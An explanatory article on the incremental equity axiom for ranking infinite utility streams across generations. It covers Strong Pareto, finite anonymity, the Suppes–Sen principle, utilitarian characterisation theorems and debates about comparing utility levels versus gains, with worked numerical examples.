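# Incremental Equity: Should It Matter Which Generation Receives a Benefit?

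## Infinite utility streams and how to rank them

Incremental equity is the principle, from ethics and welfare economics, that a gain of a fixed size is worth the same whichever generation receives it. Economists treat it as an axiom, a condition they impose on rankings to see which ones satisfy it. They rank infinite utility streams, which are endless lists of numbers that record how well off generation 1 is, then generation 2, and so on. The field is called intergenerational equity. Its founding papers are by Frank Ramsey (1928), Tjalling Koopmans (1960) and Peter Diamond (1965), and it applies to decisions with very long-term consequences, such as those about climate or the loss of species.

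### A choice written as two streams

Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, describes an economy that cannot produce anything without trees. People can let the forest grow for a while and then cut it at full capacity until it dies out, or they can cut at a rate that the forest survives. In a short version of the example the two plans look like this:

- Use up the forest: (0.1, 0.1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, ...)
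- Keep the forest: (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, ...)

Generations 3 and 4 do four times as well if they are allowed to use up the forest. Every other generation, earlier or later, does better if the forest is kept. Most people would keep it, but it is hard to state a rule that supports that choice.

Each entry in a stream is the average well-being, or utility, of one generation. Each generation lives for one period, so no life spans two entries. Because the population size is constant, a higher average is also a higher total, and the stream need not record how many people are in each generation. The model also ignores distribution within a generation, so an entry of 3 could describe a generation in which everyone is at 3 or one in which half are at 0 and half at 6. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, assume that the problem of aggregating well-being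 within each generation has been solved, which leaves the problem of how to compare streams.

The numbers must also mean the same thing for every generation, so that if generations 1 and 50 are both at 3, they are equally well off. Adding utilities further requires that a rise from 1 to 2 be as large a gain for one generation as for another.

The assumption that the list is endless looks like the least plausible of all, since humanity will presumably come to an end. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, replies that the infinities return unless one is absolutely certain that the future is finite, and that even this certainty may not prevent them. Suppose the future has the same chance h of ending in every period. Its expected length is then 1/h periods, or 100 if h is one in a hundred. But if h is unknown, and every value between zero and some ceiling is equally likely, the very small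 values of h allow such long futures that the expected length is infinite.

### Why adding up is not enough

For a finite list, a natural way to be impartial between generations is to add up the entries. This works even for the forest. If the forest is used up, the total is 2.2. If it is kept, the total reaches 2.25 by the ninth generation and grows without limit.

Suppose one way of managing a forest gives every generation a utility of 1 and another gives every generation 2. The streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) both sum to infinity, so a rule that compares totals ranks them equally, although every generation is better off in the second. If utilities can be negative, a stream may have no total at all. For example, the running sums of (1, −2, 3, −4, ...) are 1, −1, 2, −2, and so on, which do not approach any limit.

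Averages handle the first of these problems better, because the long-run average of (1, 1, 1, ...) is 1 and that of (2, 2, 2, ...) is 2. But in (0, 1, 1, 1, ...), the average over the first n generations is (n − 1)/n, which approaches 1 as n grows. As Ord points out, this stream therefore has the same long-run average as (1, 1, 1, ...), so none of generation 1's loss counts.

Economists often make the total finite by discounting, which gives later generations' utility less weight and so abandons equal treatment. Ord instead keeps equal weights and enlarges the number system, so that (1, 1, 1, ...) has a definite infinite value and (0, 1, 1, ...) has that value minus one. Most of the literature on incremental equity assigns no numerical values to streams and only compares them in pairs, by whether one is at least as good as the other.

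### Social welfare relations

A social welfare relation is an "at least as good as" ranking of streams that is reflexive and transitive. Reflexive means that every stream is at least as good as itself, and transitive means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. The relation need not rank every pair of streams.

The simplest example is a unanimity rule, under which x is at least as good as y when every generation is at least as well off in x as in y. In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, Goodman and Lederman (2024) call this rule the Pareto preorder and use it to show how few pairs of streams a social welfare relation may be able to compare.

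*Strict preference.* x is better than y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. By the unanimity rule, (2, 2, 2, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, ...).

*Unranked pairs.* A relation leaves two streams unranked if neither is at least as good as the other. For example, the unanimity rule leaves (4, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 4, 1, 1, ...) unranked because generation 1 is better off in the first and generation 2 is better off in the second.

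*Indifference.* Two streams are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. Under unanimity alone, two different streams are never equally good. A slightly wider rule counts x as at least as good as y if every generation does at least as well in x as in y, either as x stands or after we swap the utilities of generations 1 and 2 in x. Under this rule, (4, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 4, 1, 1, ...) are equally good.

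An unranked pair differs from a tie in how it responds to small improvements. If generation 3 gains one unit in the first of those streams, the stream becomes (4, 1, 2, 1, ...). Under the widened rule, the original stream tied with (1, 4, 1, 1, ...), so the improved stream ranks above that one. Under bare unanimity, the pair stays unranked because generation 2 is still worse off in the improved stream.

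Ranking A is a subrelation of ranking B when B keeps every strict preference and every indifference of A; B may also rank pairs that A does not. Unanimity is a subrelation of the widened rule, which still puts (2, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 1, 1, ...) and adds the tie between the two streams with a 4. Unanimity is not a subrelation of the ranking that makes all streams equally good, because that ranking makes (2, 2, 2, ...) at least as good as (1, 1, 1, ...) but not better. Many theorems about infinite streams show that any relation satisfying certain axioms has a particular ranking as a subrelation, so whoever accepts the axioms must accept all of that ranking's strict preferences and indifferences.

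### Two axioms

Almost everyone who works on these rankings begins with the same pair of conditions.

**Strong Pareto.** If no generation is worse off in x than in y, and at least one is better off, then x is better than y.

The strong Pareto axiom ranks one stream above another if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off. It ranks (2, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 1, 1, ...), which totals cannot do because both are infinite. It also ranks (1, 1, 1, ...) above (0, 1, 1, ...), which long-run averages cannot do because both equal 1. Greinecker and Nielsen describe the motive as sensitivity to the plight of every generation. Lauwers calls the axiom very demanding for infinite streams, because a gain to just one of infinitely many generations must make a stream rank higher.

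**Finite anonymity.** If two generations trade utility levels and everyone else stays as they were, the new stream is exactly as good as the old one. The same holds for any rearrangement of finitely many generations.

This axiom makes (4, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 4, 1, 1, ...) equally good, along with the stream in which generation 1,000 gets the 4. The idea predates the formal axiom. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that the date at which a person lives cannot affect the value of that person's happiness, and Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to count later generations for less. Diamond's 1965 version covers only swaps between generation 1 and some other generation, but these imply swaps between any two generations. For example, we can swap generations 2 and 3 in (5, 2, 7, 3, 3, ...) by exchanging the entries of generations 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The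 stream becomes (2, 5, 7, ...), then (7, 5, 2, ...), then (5, 7, 2, ...). Each step leaves it equally good, so by transitivity the last stream is as good as the first.

The axiom is weak on its own. Dubey and Laguzzi (2021) remark in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* that the ranking on which all streams are equally good satisfies it. That ranking cannot guide a decision, but adding strong Pareto rules it out by requiring some streams to be better than others.

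The axiom covers only rearrangements that move finitely many generations. It does not apply to (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), because turning one into the other moves every generation. For this reason, Goodman and Lederman think finite anonymity falls short of the impartiality Ramsey had in mind. Strengthening the axiom to require indifference to every rearrangement would contradict Strong Pareto, because with infinitely many generations, some rearrangements turn a stream into one that is better for some generations and worse for none.

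### What the two axioms settle together

Together, the axioms produce a ranking known as the Suppes–Sen grading principle, after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen. Under this principle, x is at least as good as y if rearranging finitely many entries in y can give a stream y′ in which no generation is better off than in x.

Unanimity cannot rank the streams (5, 2, 7, 3, 3, ...) and (6, 1, 4, 3, 3, ...), because generation 1 does better in the second while generations 2 and 3 do better in the first. But swapping the entries of generations 1 and 3 in the second stream gives (4, 1, 6, 3, 3, ...), which is worse than the first stream for three generations and better for none, so the first stream is better. A quick test for two streams that differ only in their first few entries is to sort those entries from lowest to highest and compare them place by place, which here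 means comparing 2, 5, 7 with 1, 4, 6.

The gain over unanimity can be large. Goodman and Lederman object that unanimity does not even rank a world where many people are at level 1 and everyone else is at 0 above a world where only one person, not among the many, is at 1. For example, unanimity leaves (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...) and (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) unranked. Swapping the first two entries of the first stream gives (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), which is at least as high as the second stream in every position and higher in four.

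The Suppes–Sen principle also captures exactly what the two axioms require, and the proof takes only a few lines. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2004) give the proof for complete rankings in *The Possibility of Ordering Infinite Utility Streams*, and the same steps work for incomplete ones. Suppose a relation satisfies both axioms and x is at least as good as y by the Suppes–Sen principle. Then there is a finite rearrangement y′ of y that x matches or exceeds for every generation.

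1. By finite anonymity, y′ and y are equally good.
2. If x and y′ are the same stream, x is as good as y.
3. If they differ, x is higher somewhere and lower nowhere, so by Strong Pareto x is better than y′. By transitivity it is better than y.

Every comparison under the Suppes–Sen principle therefore also holds under the relation. These comparisons cannot contradict one another. Rearranging finitely many entries leaves their sum unchanged, so no stream can be better than a finite rearrangement of itself for some generations and worse for none. Conversely, any relation that has the Suppes–Sen principle as a subrelation satisfies both Strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Someone who accepts only these two axioms is thus committed to the Suppes–Sen comparisons and no others.

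Kamaga and Kojima (2008), in *Q-anonymous social welfare relations on infinite utility streams*, call the principle intuitive but "fairly weak", and the forest example supports this. Using up the forest gives two generations a utility of 1 and infinitely many generations 0, while keeping it gives every generation at least 0.25 but less than 1. Reordering finitely many generations does not change this, so neither plan can be at least as good as the other for every generation, and the principle does not rank them.

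The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking obeying both axioms exists. But his proof relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees the existence of objects without showing how to build them, and later work established that no explicit rule can produce such a ranking. Anyone who wants a usable ranking has to add a further ethical principle and accept that some pairs will stay unranked.

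### A pair that needs another principle

The smallest case that calls for such a principle has only two generations in conflict:

- x = (1, 9, 3, 3, 3, ...)
- y = (5, 5, 3, 3, 3, ...)

Generation 1 is four units better off in y, generation 2 is four units better off in x, and the streams are identical from generation 3 onwards. Rearranging the generations doesn't make either stream at least as good as the other, because no generation in y reaches 9, as one does in x, and only one generation in x reaches 5, as two do in y.

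The axioms so far allow any ranking of x and y. One could prefer y because it is more equal, or x for its high peak, without breaking Strong Pareto or finite anonymity. Incremental equity compares only the sizes of the gain and the loss. Both are four units, so the streams are equally good, regardless of which generation was poorer. Finite anonymity does not imply this, because it covers only cases in which generations exchange utility levels, and exchanging a 1 and a 9 does not produce two 5s. The remaining question is whether a gain of four units counts the same when it raises a generation from 1 to 5 as when it raises one from 5 to 9.

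## What the incremental equity axiom says

Anyone who accepts incremental equity answers yes to that question. The axiom and its name come from *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 1999), a survey of utilitarianism drafted for a handbook. Utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another when its total well-being is larger. The survey's setting has a fixed number of people, each with a number for how well their whole life goes, and does not include generations or an endless future.

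Most of the survey's arguments for utilitarianism limit the information that a ranking may use. In one, for example, we can compare how much two people gain or lose but cannot tell which of them is better off, so only certain rankings remain possible. Incremental equity gave Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson an argument that needs no such limit. When the handbook came out, they announced it as a new result in the abstract of *Utilitarianism and the theory of justice* (2002).

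Kamaga and Kojima extended the axiom to infinite streams in a paper whose first version dates from September 2007 and which *Social Choice and Welfare* published in 2009. They wanted to compare three rankings by how each settles a conflict between two generations when all other generations' utility levels stay the same. For two of the rankings, economists already had axioms about such conflicts, both favouring the worse-off generation. For the utilitarian ranking, they had only an axiom about which comparisons of utility are meaningful, and incremental equity supplied the missing axiom about conflicts.

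Blackorby and colleagues describe the axiom as a kind of impartiality towards increases and decreases in utility. Under it, all possible recipients of a gain have the same claim to it. The word "equity" can mislead here, because the axiom gives no weight to reducing inequality between recipients.

### Two formulations of one condition

Blackorby and colleagues start from a single list and ask who should receive a change.

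Under the **increment form** of the axiom, for any list u, any number d and any two people j and k, adding d to j's utility in u is exactly as good as adding d to k's utility in u.

In symbols, u + d·1ⱼ ~ u + d·1ₖ. Here 1ⱼ is the list with a 1 in place j and 0 everywhere else, and ~ means "equally good". Kamaga and Kojima instead compare two finished streams.

Under the difference form of incremental equity, streams x and y are equally good if there are two generations i and j such that xᵢ − yᵢ = yⱼ − xⱼ, and every other generation has the same utility in both streams.

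The equation requires that whatever generation i gains when we pass from y to x, generation j loses. Each form implies the other, and the proof takes one line in each direction:

- *From increments to differences.* Write d for xᵢ − yᵢ, and let u be the stream with yᵢ in place i, xⱼ in place j and the shared levels elsewhere. Adding d to generation i turns u into x, and adding d to generation j turns u into y, so x and y are equally good.
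- *From differences to increments.* Let x be u with d added to generation i, and y be u with d added to generation j. Then xᵢ − yᵢ = d = yⱼ − xⱼ and the other entries agree, so x and y are equally good.

The earlier pair, (1, 9, 3, 3, ...) and (5, 5, 3, 3, ...), fits both forms. It fits the difference form directly. For the increment form, start from (1, 5, 3, 3, ...). Adding four units to generation 2 gives the first stream, and adding four units to generation 1 gives the second.

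The third reading, which Blackorby and colleagues use in their proof, is that incremental equity is equivalent to indifference to every lossless transfer of utility between two people. Suppose we take d away from person j in u. By the increment form, giving d back to j is exactly as good as giving it to k. The first restores u and the second completes a transfer from j to k, so u is exactly as good as the stream after the transfer. If generation 1 gives up four units and generation 2 receives only three, the result is one unit short of a full transfer, so by Strong Pareto it is worse than the original stream.

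### How far the axiom reaches

Neither form limits the size of d. Accepting the axiom for small changes, where the ethical stakes look low, commits one to accepting it for large changes too. If moving 0.01 units between two generations is always a matter of indifference, whatever their levels, then by transitivity so is moving four units, since that is the same as moving 0.01 units four hundred times. A critic who objects to large transfers therefore has to object to some small ones as well.

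The change may also be a loss. Suppose generations 1 and 2 are both at 9, and one of them must lose four units. The outcomes are (5, 9) and (9, 5), which are both (5, 5) plus four units for one generation. Any choice about who bears a loss can be rewritten as a choice about who receives a gain from a lower starting point, so an axiom that mentioned only gains would cover losses as well.

The levels of the two generations don't affect the comparison, as Kamaga and Kojima point out. A transfer from a generation at 1 to a generation at 1,000 leaves the stream as good as before, and so does a transfer in the opposite direction. Under Pigou–Dalton equity, by contrast, the levels matter. As Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) define it in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms*, a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off generation makes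 the stream better if the giver remains better off than the receiver.

Incremental equity covers a single transfer, and transitivity extends it to any finite number of transfers, but not to infinitely many. Suppose that in (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) every odd-numbered generation gives its unit to the next one, which produces (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). After any finite number of these transfers, all but finitely many generations still have what they started with, so no finite chain of transfers reaches the second stream. Rankings that satisfy the axiom can therefore disagree about this pair. One such ranking, which *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams* (2025) derives from a short list of axioms, compares streams by their long-run average where it exists. Changing one generation's benefit does not affect that average, so the ranking satisfies incremental equity, and it treats the two streams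 as equally good because both average one half. Another ranking treats streams as equally good only when finitely many transfers connect them and leaves all other pairs unranked. It also satisfies the axiom, but it does not compare these two streams.

### Gains in well-being and gains in goods

The d in the axiom is an amount of well-being, not of money, food or timber. Blackorby and colleagues want utility to cover everything that makes a life go well for the person who lives it, including health, length of life, liberty, accomplishment and good relationships. The same basket of goods may add much more to one person's utility than to another's.

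Suppose that a generation that consumes c units of goods has a utility of √c. A poor generation that consumes 100 units has a utility of 10, and a rich one that consumes 400 has a utility of 20. Another 44 units would raise the poor generation's utility to √144 = 12. Raising the rich generation's utility by the same amount, to √484 = 22, would take 84 units. Under incremental equity, giving 44 units to the poor generation is therefore exactly as good as giving 84 to the rich one. Giving the rich generation 44 units would not be equally good, since that would raise its utility by only about 1.07.

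Moving goods is then different from moving utility. If the rich generation hands over 44 units of goods, it loses about 1.13 units of utility and the poor generation gains 2. Anyone who accepts incremental equity and Strong Pareto must call that an improvement. Blackorby and colleagues point out in their introduction that utilitarians are indifferent to how a fixed total of utility is distributed, but need not be indifferent to inequality of income or to people's special needs.

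Writers on the subject do not always distinguish goods from utility. Dubey and Laguzzi describe a Pigou–Dalton transfer as moving "a good" from a rich person to a poor one, although they formally define it only in terms of utility levels.

The argument for sharing goods more equally assumes that everyone turns goods into well-being in the same way. *Income Anonymity* (2023) considers people who do so at different rates. Suppose that one person gets 3√c utility from c units of consumption and another gets √c. Total utility is then highest when the first person receives 90 of every 100 units. As the rates move further apart, the division that maximizes total utility gives nearly everything to one person. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that fairness concerns the resources devoted to each person's life, so an equal division is best whatever the rates are. *Income Anonymity* turns this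 idea into an axiom under which each person's income matters equally for social welfare.

Someone can therefore believe in counting everyone's resource gains equally and still reject incremental equity. Which principle helps a disadvantaged generation more depends on the disadvantage. For example, two generations might have the same utility function √c, except that one lives in a harsh climate.

- If the climate halves the well-being that any basket of goods yields, the highest total of utility gives that generation only a fifth of the goods. An equal division of resources would treat it better.
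- If the climate imposes a fixed cost, say 44 units for flood defences before any consumption does any good, the highest total gives that generation 44 units more than the other. An equal division of resources would treat it worse.

Incremental equity supports neither policy until someone has worked out what the goods do for each generation.

### The theorem for a finite population

Blackorby and colleagues pair incremental equity with weak Pareto, the condition that one list is better than another if everyone is better off in it. This condition is weaker than Strong Pareto. They consider orderings, which are rankings that rank every pair of lists.

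**Theorem.** An ordering of lists of n utility levels satisfies weak Pareto and incremental equity if and only if it is the utilitarian ordering, which ranks the lists by their totals.

The utilitarian ordering satisfies both conditions, because the total rises when everyone's utility rises, and adding d to one person's utility changes the total by the same amount as adding it to another's. The harder part is proving that no other ordering satisfies them. With only one person, this follows from weak Pareto alone. With two or more people, the proof transfers utility between them until everyone has the average.

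1. Let m be the average of the list u. Transfer u₁ − m from person 1 to the last person, so that person 1 is left with exactly m. If u₁ is below m, the amount is negative and the utility flows the other way.
2. Do the same for person 2, person 3 and so on, always with the last person as the partner. By incremental equity, each transfer leaves the list exactly as good as it was.
3. After n − 1 transfers everyone but the last person has m. The total has not changed, so the last person has nm − (n − 1)m, which is also m. By transitivity, u is exactly as good as the list in which everyone has m.
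4. Treat a second list v in the same way, and call its average m′. If m is larger than m′, everyone is better off in the level list for u than in the level list for v, so weak Pareto makes u better than v. If the averages are the same, the two level lists are identical, so u and v are equally good.

Both lists have n people, so the one with the larger average also has the larger total, and the ordering is the utilitarian one.

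The distribution (8, 3, 1) has an average of 4. If person 1 passes four units to person 3, the result is (4, 3, 5). If person 3 then passes one unit to person 2, the result is (4, 4, 4), so (8, 3, 1) is exactly as good as (4, 4, 4). The distribution (4, 4, 1) has an average of 3. If persons 1 and 2 each pass one unit to person 3, the result is (3, 3, 3), so (4, 4, 1) is exactly as good as (3, 3, 3). Everyone is better off in (4, 4, 4) than in (3, 3, 3), so (8, 3, 1) is better than (4, 4, 1).

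The Suppes–Sen principle cannot rank that last pair. Sorted from lowest to highest, the lists are 1, 3, 8 and 1, 4, 4, and neither is at least as high as the other in every place. Many people would choose (4, 4, 1), in which the middle person does better and nobody is far ahead. To defend that choice while keeping weak Pareto, they have to reject one of the transfers, most obviously the one that moved four units from a person at 8 to a person at 1 and counted as no improvement.

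Almost all of the theorem's ethical content comes from incremental equity. By itself, the axiom makes any two lists with the same total equally good. Weak Pareto adds only that more is better than less, which rules out rankings that prefer smaller totals. The proof does not need to assume that the ordering is complete, because every list is as good as one in which everyone has the average, and weak Pareto ranks all such equal lists. Kamaga and Kojima concede that the axiom may seem "quite strong". They defend it as a way to show what sets utilitarian rankings apart from others when two generations are in conflict, and it does this well. It is less effective at persuading someone who doubts utilitarianism, because they are likely to object to the axiom itself.

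The proof fails for infinite streams because there is no last generation to absorb what the others pass on, and there may be no average to aim for. Kamaga and Kojima's theorem for infinite streams therefore uses chains of transfers only within a finite stretch of the future, and it assumes Strong Pareto instead of weak Pareto.

Blackorby and colleagues' other arguments for utilitarianism assume anonymity, but this one does not need to, because incremental equity implies it. If two people at levels 5 and 2 exchange levels, the effect is the same as transferring three units from the first to the second, so incremental equity makes the two lists equally good. Any rearrangement of finitely many people is a series of such exchanges. Kamaga and Kojima note that the same holds for generations, so incremental equity implies finite anonymity for them too.

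## From treating generations alike to treating their gains alike

Incremental equity implies finite anonymity, but the reverse does not hold. Someone can be certain that generations deserve equal treatment and still deny that a gain is worth the same whichever generation receives it. Deriving incremental equity from finite anonymity requires one more premise, which is much easier to dispute than equal treatment.

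### The case for equal treatment

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) begins with a single life. A prudent person does not care less about an experience merely because it comes later. Sidgwick allows that the future is less certain than the present, and that a week ten years from now may matter more than this week if the person has become better able to enjoy it, but neither reason concerns the date itself.

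He then moves from one life to many. A person's good is made up of the goods of successive moments, and universal good is made up of the goods of all individuals. No one's good is more important "from the point of view ... of the Universe" than anyone else's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other. It follows that a utilitarian must care about later generations as much as about contemporaries, except to the extent that our effects on them, and even their existence, are less certain.

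Sidgwick takes these principles to be self-evident, but also offers a check on them. He expects that an ordinary person, if asked, would firmly deny that it is right to pursue their own happiness when this deprives someone else of a greater happiness and no third person gains.

Finite anonymity rests on the idea that a difference of date or person is not in itself a reason to treat people differently. A separate idea is that we should not prefer a smaller good to a greater one, whenever they occur and whoever receives them. This second idea is much closer to incremental equity because it compares amounts of good. Sidgwick arrives at it by conceiving of good as a "mathematical whole" with parts that we can compare and combine. Someone can accept the first idea without thinking of good in this way.

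Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, keeps the two ideas further apart. He asked how much of its income a nation should save, and refused to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones, a practice that in his view "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". If he is right, people who discount the future misjudge how good distant enjoyments will be, and this mistake does not justify discounting. His one-sentence argument does not answer someone who pictures the future vividly and still cares more about their own time. Ramsey also assumes that enjoyments and sacrifices at different times can be "calculated independently and added". He lists this among his simplifying assumptions and gives no ethical argument for it.

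### Impartial rankings that reject incremental equity

The leximin ranking compares streams by their worst-off generation, and compares the next-worst-off only if there is a tie. It prefers (5, 5, 3, 3, ...) to (1, 9, 3, 3, ...) because the worst-off generation has 3 in the first stream and 1 in the second. The ranking doesn't depend on which generation is worst off, so it satisfies finite anonymity. But it violates incremental equity, which makes the two streams equally good because they differ only by a transfer of four units between two generations.

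Leximin is an extreme case, but there are many milder ones. d’Aspremont (2007), in *Formal welfarism and intergenerational equity*, describes a large family of rules that first transform each utility by some increasing function and then add up the results. For the first two generations in the example, with utilities that are never negative, three such functions give:

| Function | (1, 9) | (5, 5) | Better stream |
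|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2.24 + 2.24 = 4.47 | (5, 5) |
| No change | 1 + 9 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Equally good |
| Square | 1 + 81 = 82 | 25 + 25 = 50 | (1, 9) |

All three rules satisfy Strong Pareto, and they are anonymous because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Finite anonymity therefore permits almost any view about how much a gain is worth given the level it starts from, as long as we apply the same view to every generation.

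Sidgwick himself would have rejected incremental equity, but only because he favored equality when totals were tied. He noticed that the goal of the greatest total happiness gives no reason to prefer one distribution of the same total over another, so he added a principle of equal distribution, which he thought was the only distributive principle that needed no special justification. Since our estimates of happiness are rough, he expected apparent ties to be common, so the addition would matter in practice. A ranking that compares totals first and then uses equality to break ties puts (5, 5, 3, 3, ...) above (1, 9, 3, 3, ...).

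### The missing premise

The economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra used the following axiom, which they called partial unit comparability, to derive a utilitarian rule for infinite streams. Kamaga and Kojima call it partial translation scale invariance.

**Partial translation scale invariance.** Suppose that the utility streams x and y are identical after some generation n, and that x is at least as good as y. Then for any stream u, x + u is at least as good as y + u.

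The amounts in the added stream u can differ across generations and can be negative. The condition is partial because it covers only pairs of streams that differ in finitely many generations.

Together with finite anonymity, it yields incremental equity in three steps:

1. Start with every generation at 0. Give d to generation i alone to make one stream, and d to generation j alone to make another.
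2. Swapping the levels of i and j turns one of these streams into the other, so by finite anonymity they are equally good.
3. The streams differ only in generations i and j, so invariance applies. Add u to both. Each was at least as good as the other before, so each still is. Hence u with d added to generation i is exactly as good as u with d added to generation j.

For example, finite anonymity makes (0, 4, 0, 0, ...) and (4, 0, 0, 0, ...) equally good. Adding (1, 5, 3, 3, ...) to both gives (1, 9, 3, 3, ...) and (5, 5, 3, 3, ...), so these are equally good too.

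When two generations start at the same level, whether or not it is 0, giving four units to one or to the other produces two streams that are rearrangements of each other. Finite anonymity is therefore enough to make equal gains equally good from equal starting points. Invariance extends that result to generations that start at different levels. Supporters of leximin reject this extension. They rank (5, 5, 3, 3, ...) above (1, 9, 3, 3, ...). If we add four units to generation 1 and subtract four from generation 2 in both streams, the first becomes (9, 1, 3, 3, ...) and the second becomes (5, 5, 3, 3, ...). Leximin now prefers the second, reversing its ranking. The tie-break in favour of equality violates Invariance in the same way.

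Neither finite anonymity nor invariance implies the other. Leximin satisfies finite anonymity but violates invariance, and discounting does the reverse. Suppose each generation's utility counts half as much as the previous generation's. Four units then count as 4 for generation 1 and as 2 for generation 2, so (4, 0, 0, ...) is better than (0, 4, 0, ...), which violates finite anonymity. Consistent with invariance, adding the same stream to both leaves the weighted difference between them at 2, whatever the stream.

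Conversely, given Strong Pareto, incremental equity implies both premises. Finite anonymity follows at once. For invariance, suppose that x and y agree after generation n and that x is at least as good as y. Let s be the total of the first n generations in x minus their total in y. A finite series of transfers, each neutral under incremental equity, turns x into a copy of y in which generation 1 has s more. If s were negative, Strong Pareto would make x worse than y, so s must be zero or positive. Adding u to both streams leaves s unchanged, so similar transfers turn x + u into a copy of y + u in which generation 1 has s more. By Strong Pareto, x + u is therefore at least as good as y + u.

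This argument requires strong Pareto. One ranking that violates it compares streams with finitely many non-zero entries and prefers the one whose total is closer to 10. This ranking is indifferent to all transfers, so it satisfies incremental equity. It prefers a total of 10 to a total of 0, but adding ten units to generation 1 in both streams changes the totals to 20 and 10 and reverses the preference.

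### Comparing gains without comparing levels

Invariance makes two separate demands on a ranking, and one is far easier to defend than the other.

The easier demand concerns generations that a choice does not affect. If x and y give generation 50 the same utility, then raising that utility by the same amount in both streams should not change which is better. Blackorby and colleagues reach this conclusion from the modest assumption that a ranking of two outcomes should not depend on the utilities of people whose lives are already over and are the same in both. Choosing a climate policy, for instance, should not require knowing how happy the Romans were. They also assume a version of Strong Pareto under which only lifetime utilities matter, not dates of birth or lengths of life. We may then redate the lives of all the unaffected people, without changing the ranking, so that these lives are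 over before anyone else's begins. The ranking therefore cannot depend on the utilities of anyone the choice does not affect. Their proof covers a finite population of at least three people.

This demand does not favour utilitarianism over its rivals, because leximin and the sum of square roots both meet it. Utilitarianism is set apart by the further demand that we can ignore the levels of the generations whose interests conflict. If one generation is at 1 and another at 1,000, why should that make no difference to how we judge a transfer between them?

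One answer is that we may be unable to tell. Kamaga and Kojima interpret invariance as the condition that we can compare differences in utility between finitely many generations but cannot compare levels. If two rooms have clocks that run at the same speed but were never set to the same time, we can tell which room's meeting lasted longer but not which started first. If utility is like this, adding 100 to all of generation 1's numbers changes nothing real, just as resetting a clock does not lengthen a meeting. A ranking that changes after the addition therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of notation.

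The economists Claude d’Aspremont and Louis Gevers turned this idea into an argument for utilitarianism in 1977. Blackorby and colleagues present a stronger version, in which the ranking of two lists may not change when we shift each person's numbers by an amount of our choosing. For a finite population, anonymity, weak Pareto and this requirement leave only the ranking by totals. The proof reduces any two lists with the same total to identical lists. Take (8, 3, 1) and (5, 5, 2), which both add up to 12:

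1. In each place, subtract the smaller of the two entries from both lists, which means subtracting (5, 3, 1). The lists become (3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 1).
2. Sort each list from highest to lowest, as anonymity allows. They are now (3, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0).
3. Subtract the smaller entries again, here (2, 0, 0). This leaves (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).
4. Sort once more. Both lists are now (1, 0, 0), so the original lists are equally good.

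The argument also counts against the square-root rule, which ranks (1, 9) and (4, 4) equally because the square roots in each list sum to 4. Moving the zero of the first person's scale by five units turns the lists into (6, 9) and (9, 4). These score about 5.45 and 5, so the rule now ranks the first list higher. Blackorby and colleagues conclude that such rules need a kind of comparison between transformed utilities that is hard to justify, which gives untransformed utilities an advantage.

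This defence works only if we know exactly the right amount. The less we can compare, the more changes to the numbers are harmless, and the fewer rankings survive:

| What we can compare | Harmless changes to the numbers | Rankings that survive alongside anonymity and Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Gains within one life only | Stretch and shift each person's numbers separately | None |
| Gains of different people | Stretch everyone's numbers by one factor; shift each person's separately | Ranking by totals |
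| Gains and levels of different people | Stretch and shift everyone's numbers in the same way | Ranking by totals, leximin and others |

d’Aspremont recalls the result in the top row, and a small example shows why it holds. By anonymity, (4, 0) is as good as (0, 4). If doubling the first person's numbers is harmless, (8, 0) is as good as (0, 4), and therefore as good as (4, 0). That contradicts Strong Pareto. So a defender of utilitarianism must be sceptical enough about measurement to give up comparisons of levels, but not so sceptical as to give up comparisons of gains.

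It is not obvious that any method of measurement supports this position. d'Aspremont (1985) reviews several in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*. In 1952, Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed counting the just-noticeable steps a person can distinguish between two alternatives, and treating every step as equal in size for everyone. This would measure gains without measuring levels. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected with a case of two voters and two candidates. One voter can place 98 other people between the candidates, so 99 steps separate them. The other voter only distinguishes people who are for a single issue from those who are against it, so one step separates the candidates. Counting steps lets the first voter decide, although the second may feel more strongly. Yew-Kwang Ng replied in 1975 that people's thresholds for various feelings are in fact nearly the same, but d'Aspremont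 does not think this provides a fundamental reason to use the method.

D'Aspremont finds extended sympathy the most fruitful approach. It asks whether one would rather be person j in one situation or person k in another, and the answers compare levels of well-being. He adds that comparing two people is in practice about as hard as comparing one person at two times, and most of us are willing to say that someone is better off than they were ten years ago.

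If we can compare levels, the argument from measurement fails. Shifting one generation's numbers is no longer harmless, because it can change which of two generations is worse off. We may still decide to ignore levels, but we then need an ethical reason, and a supporter of leximin will ask for one. The setting of infinite streams adds to the difficulty because it assumes that two generations with a utility of 3 are equally well off. Finite anonymity owes much of its appeal to this assumption, since we can see a swap of 5 and 2 as an exchange of two ways of living only if the numbers mean the same for both generations. It is awkward to rely on comparisons of levels for one premise and deny them for the other.

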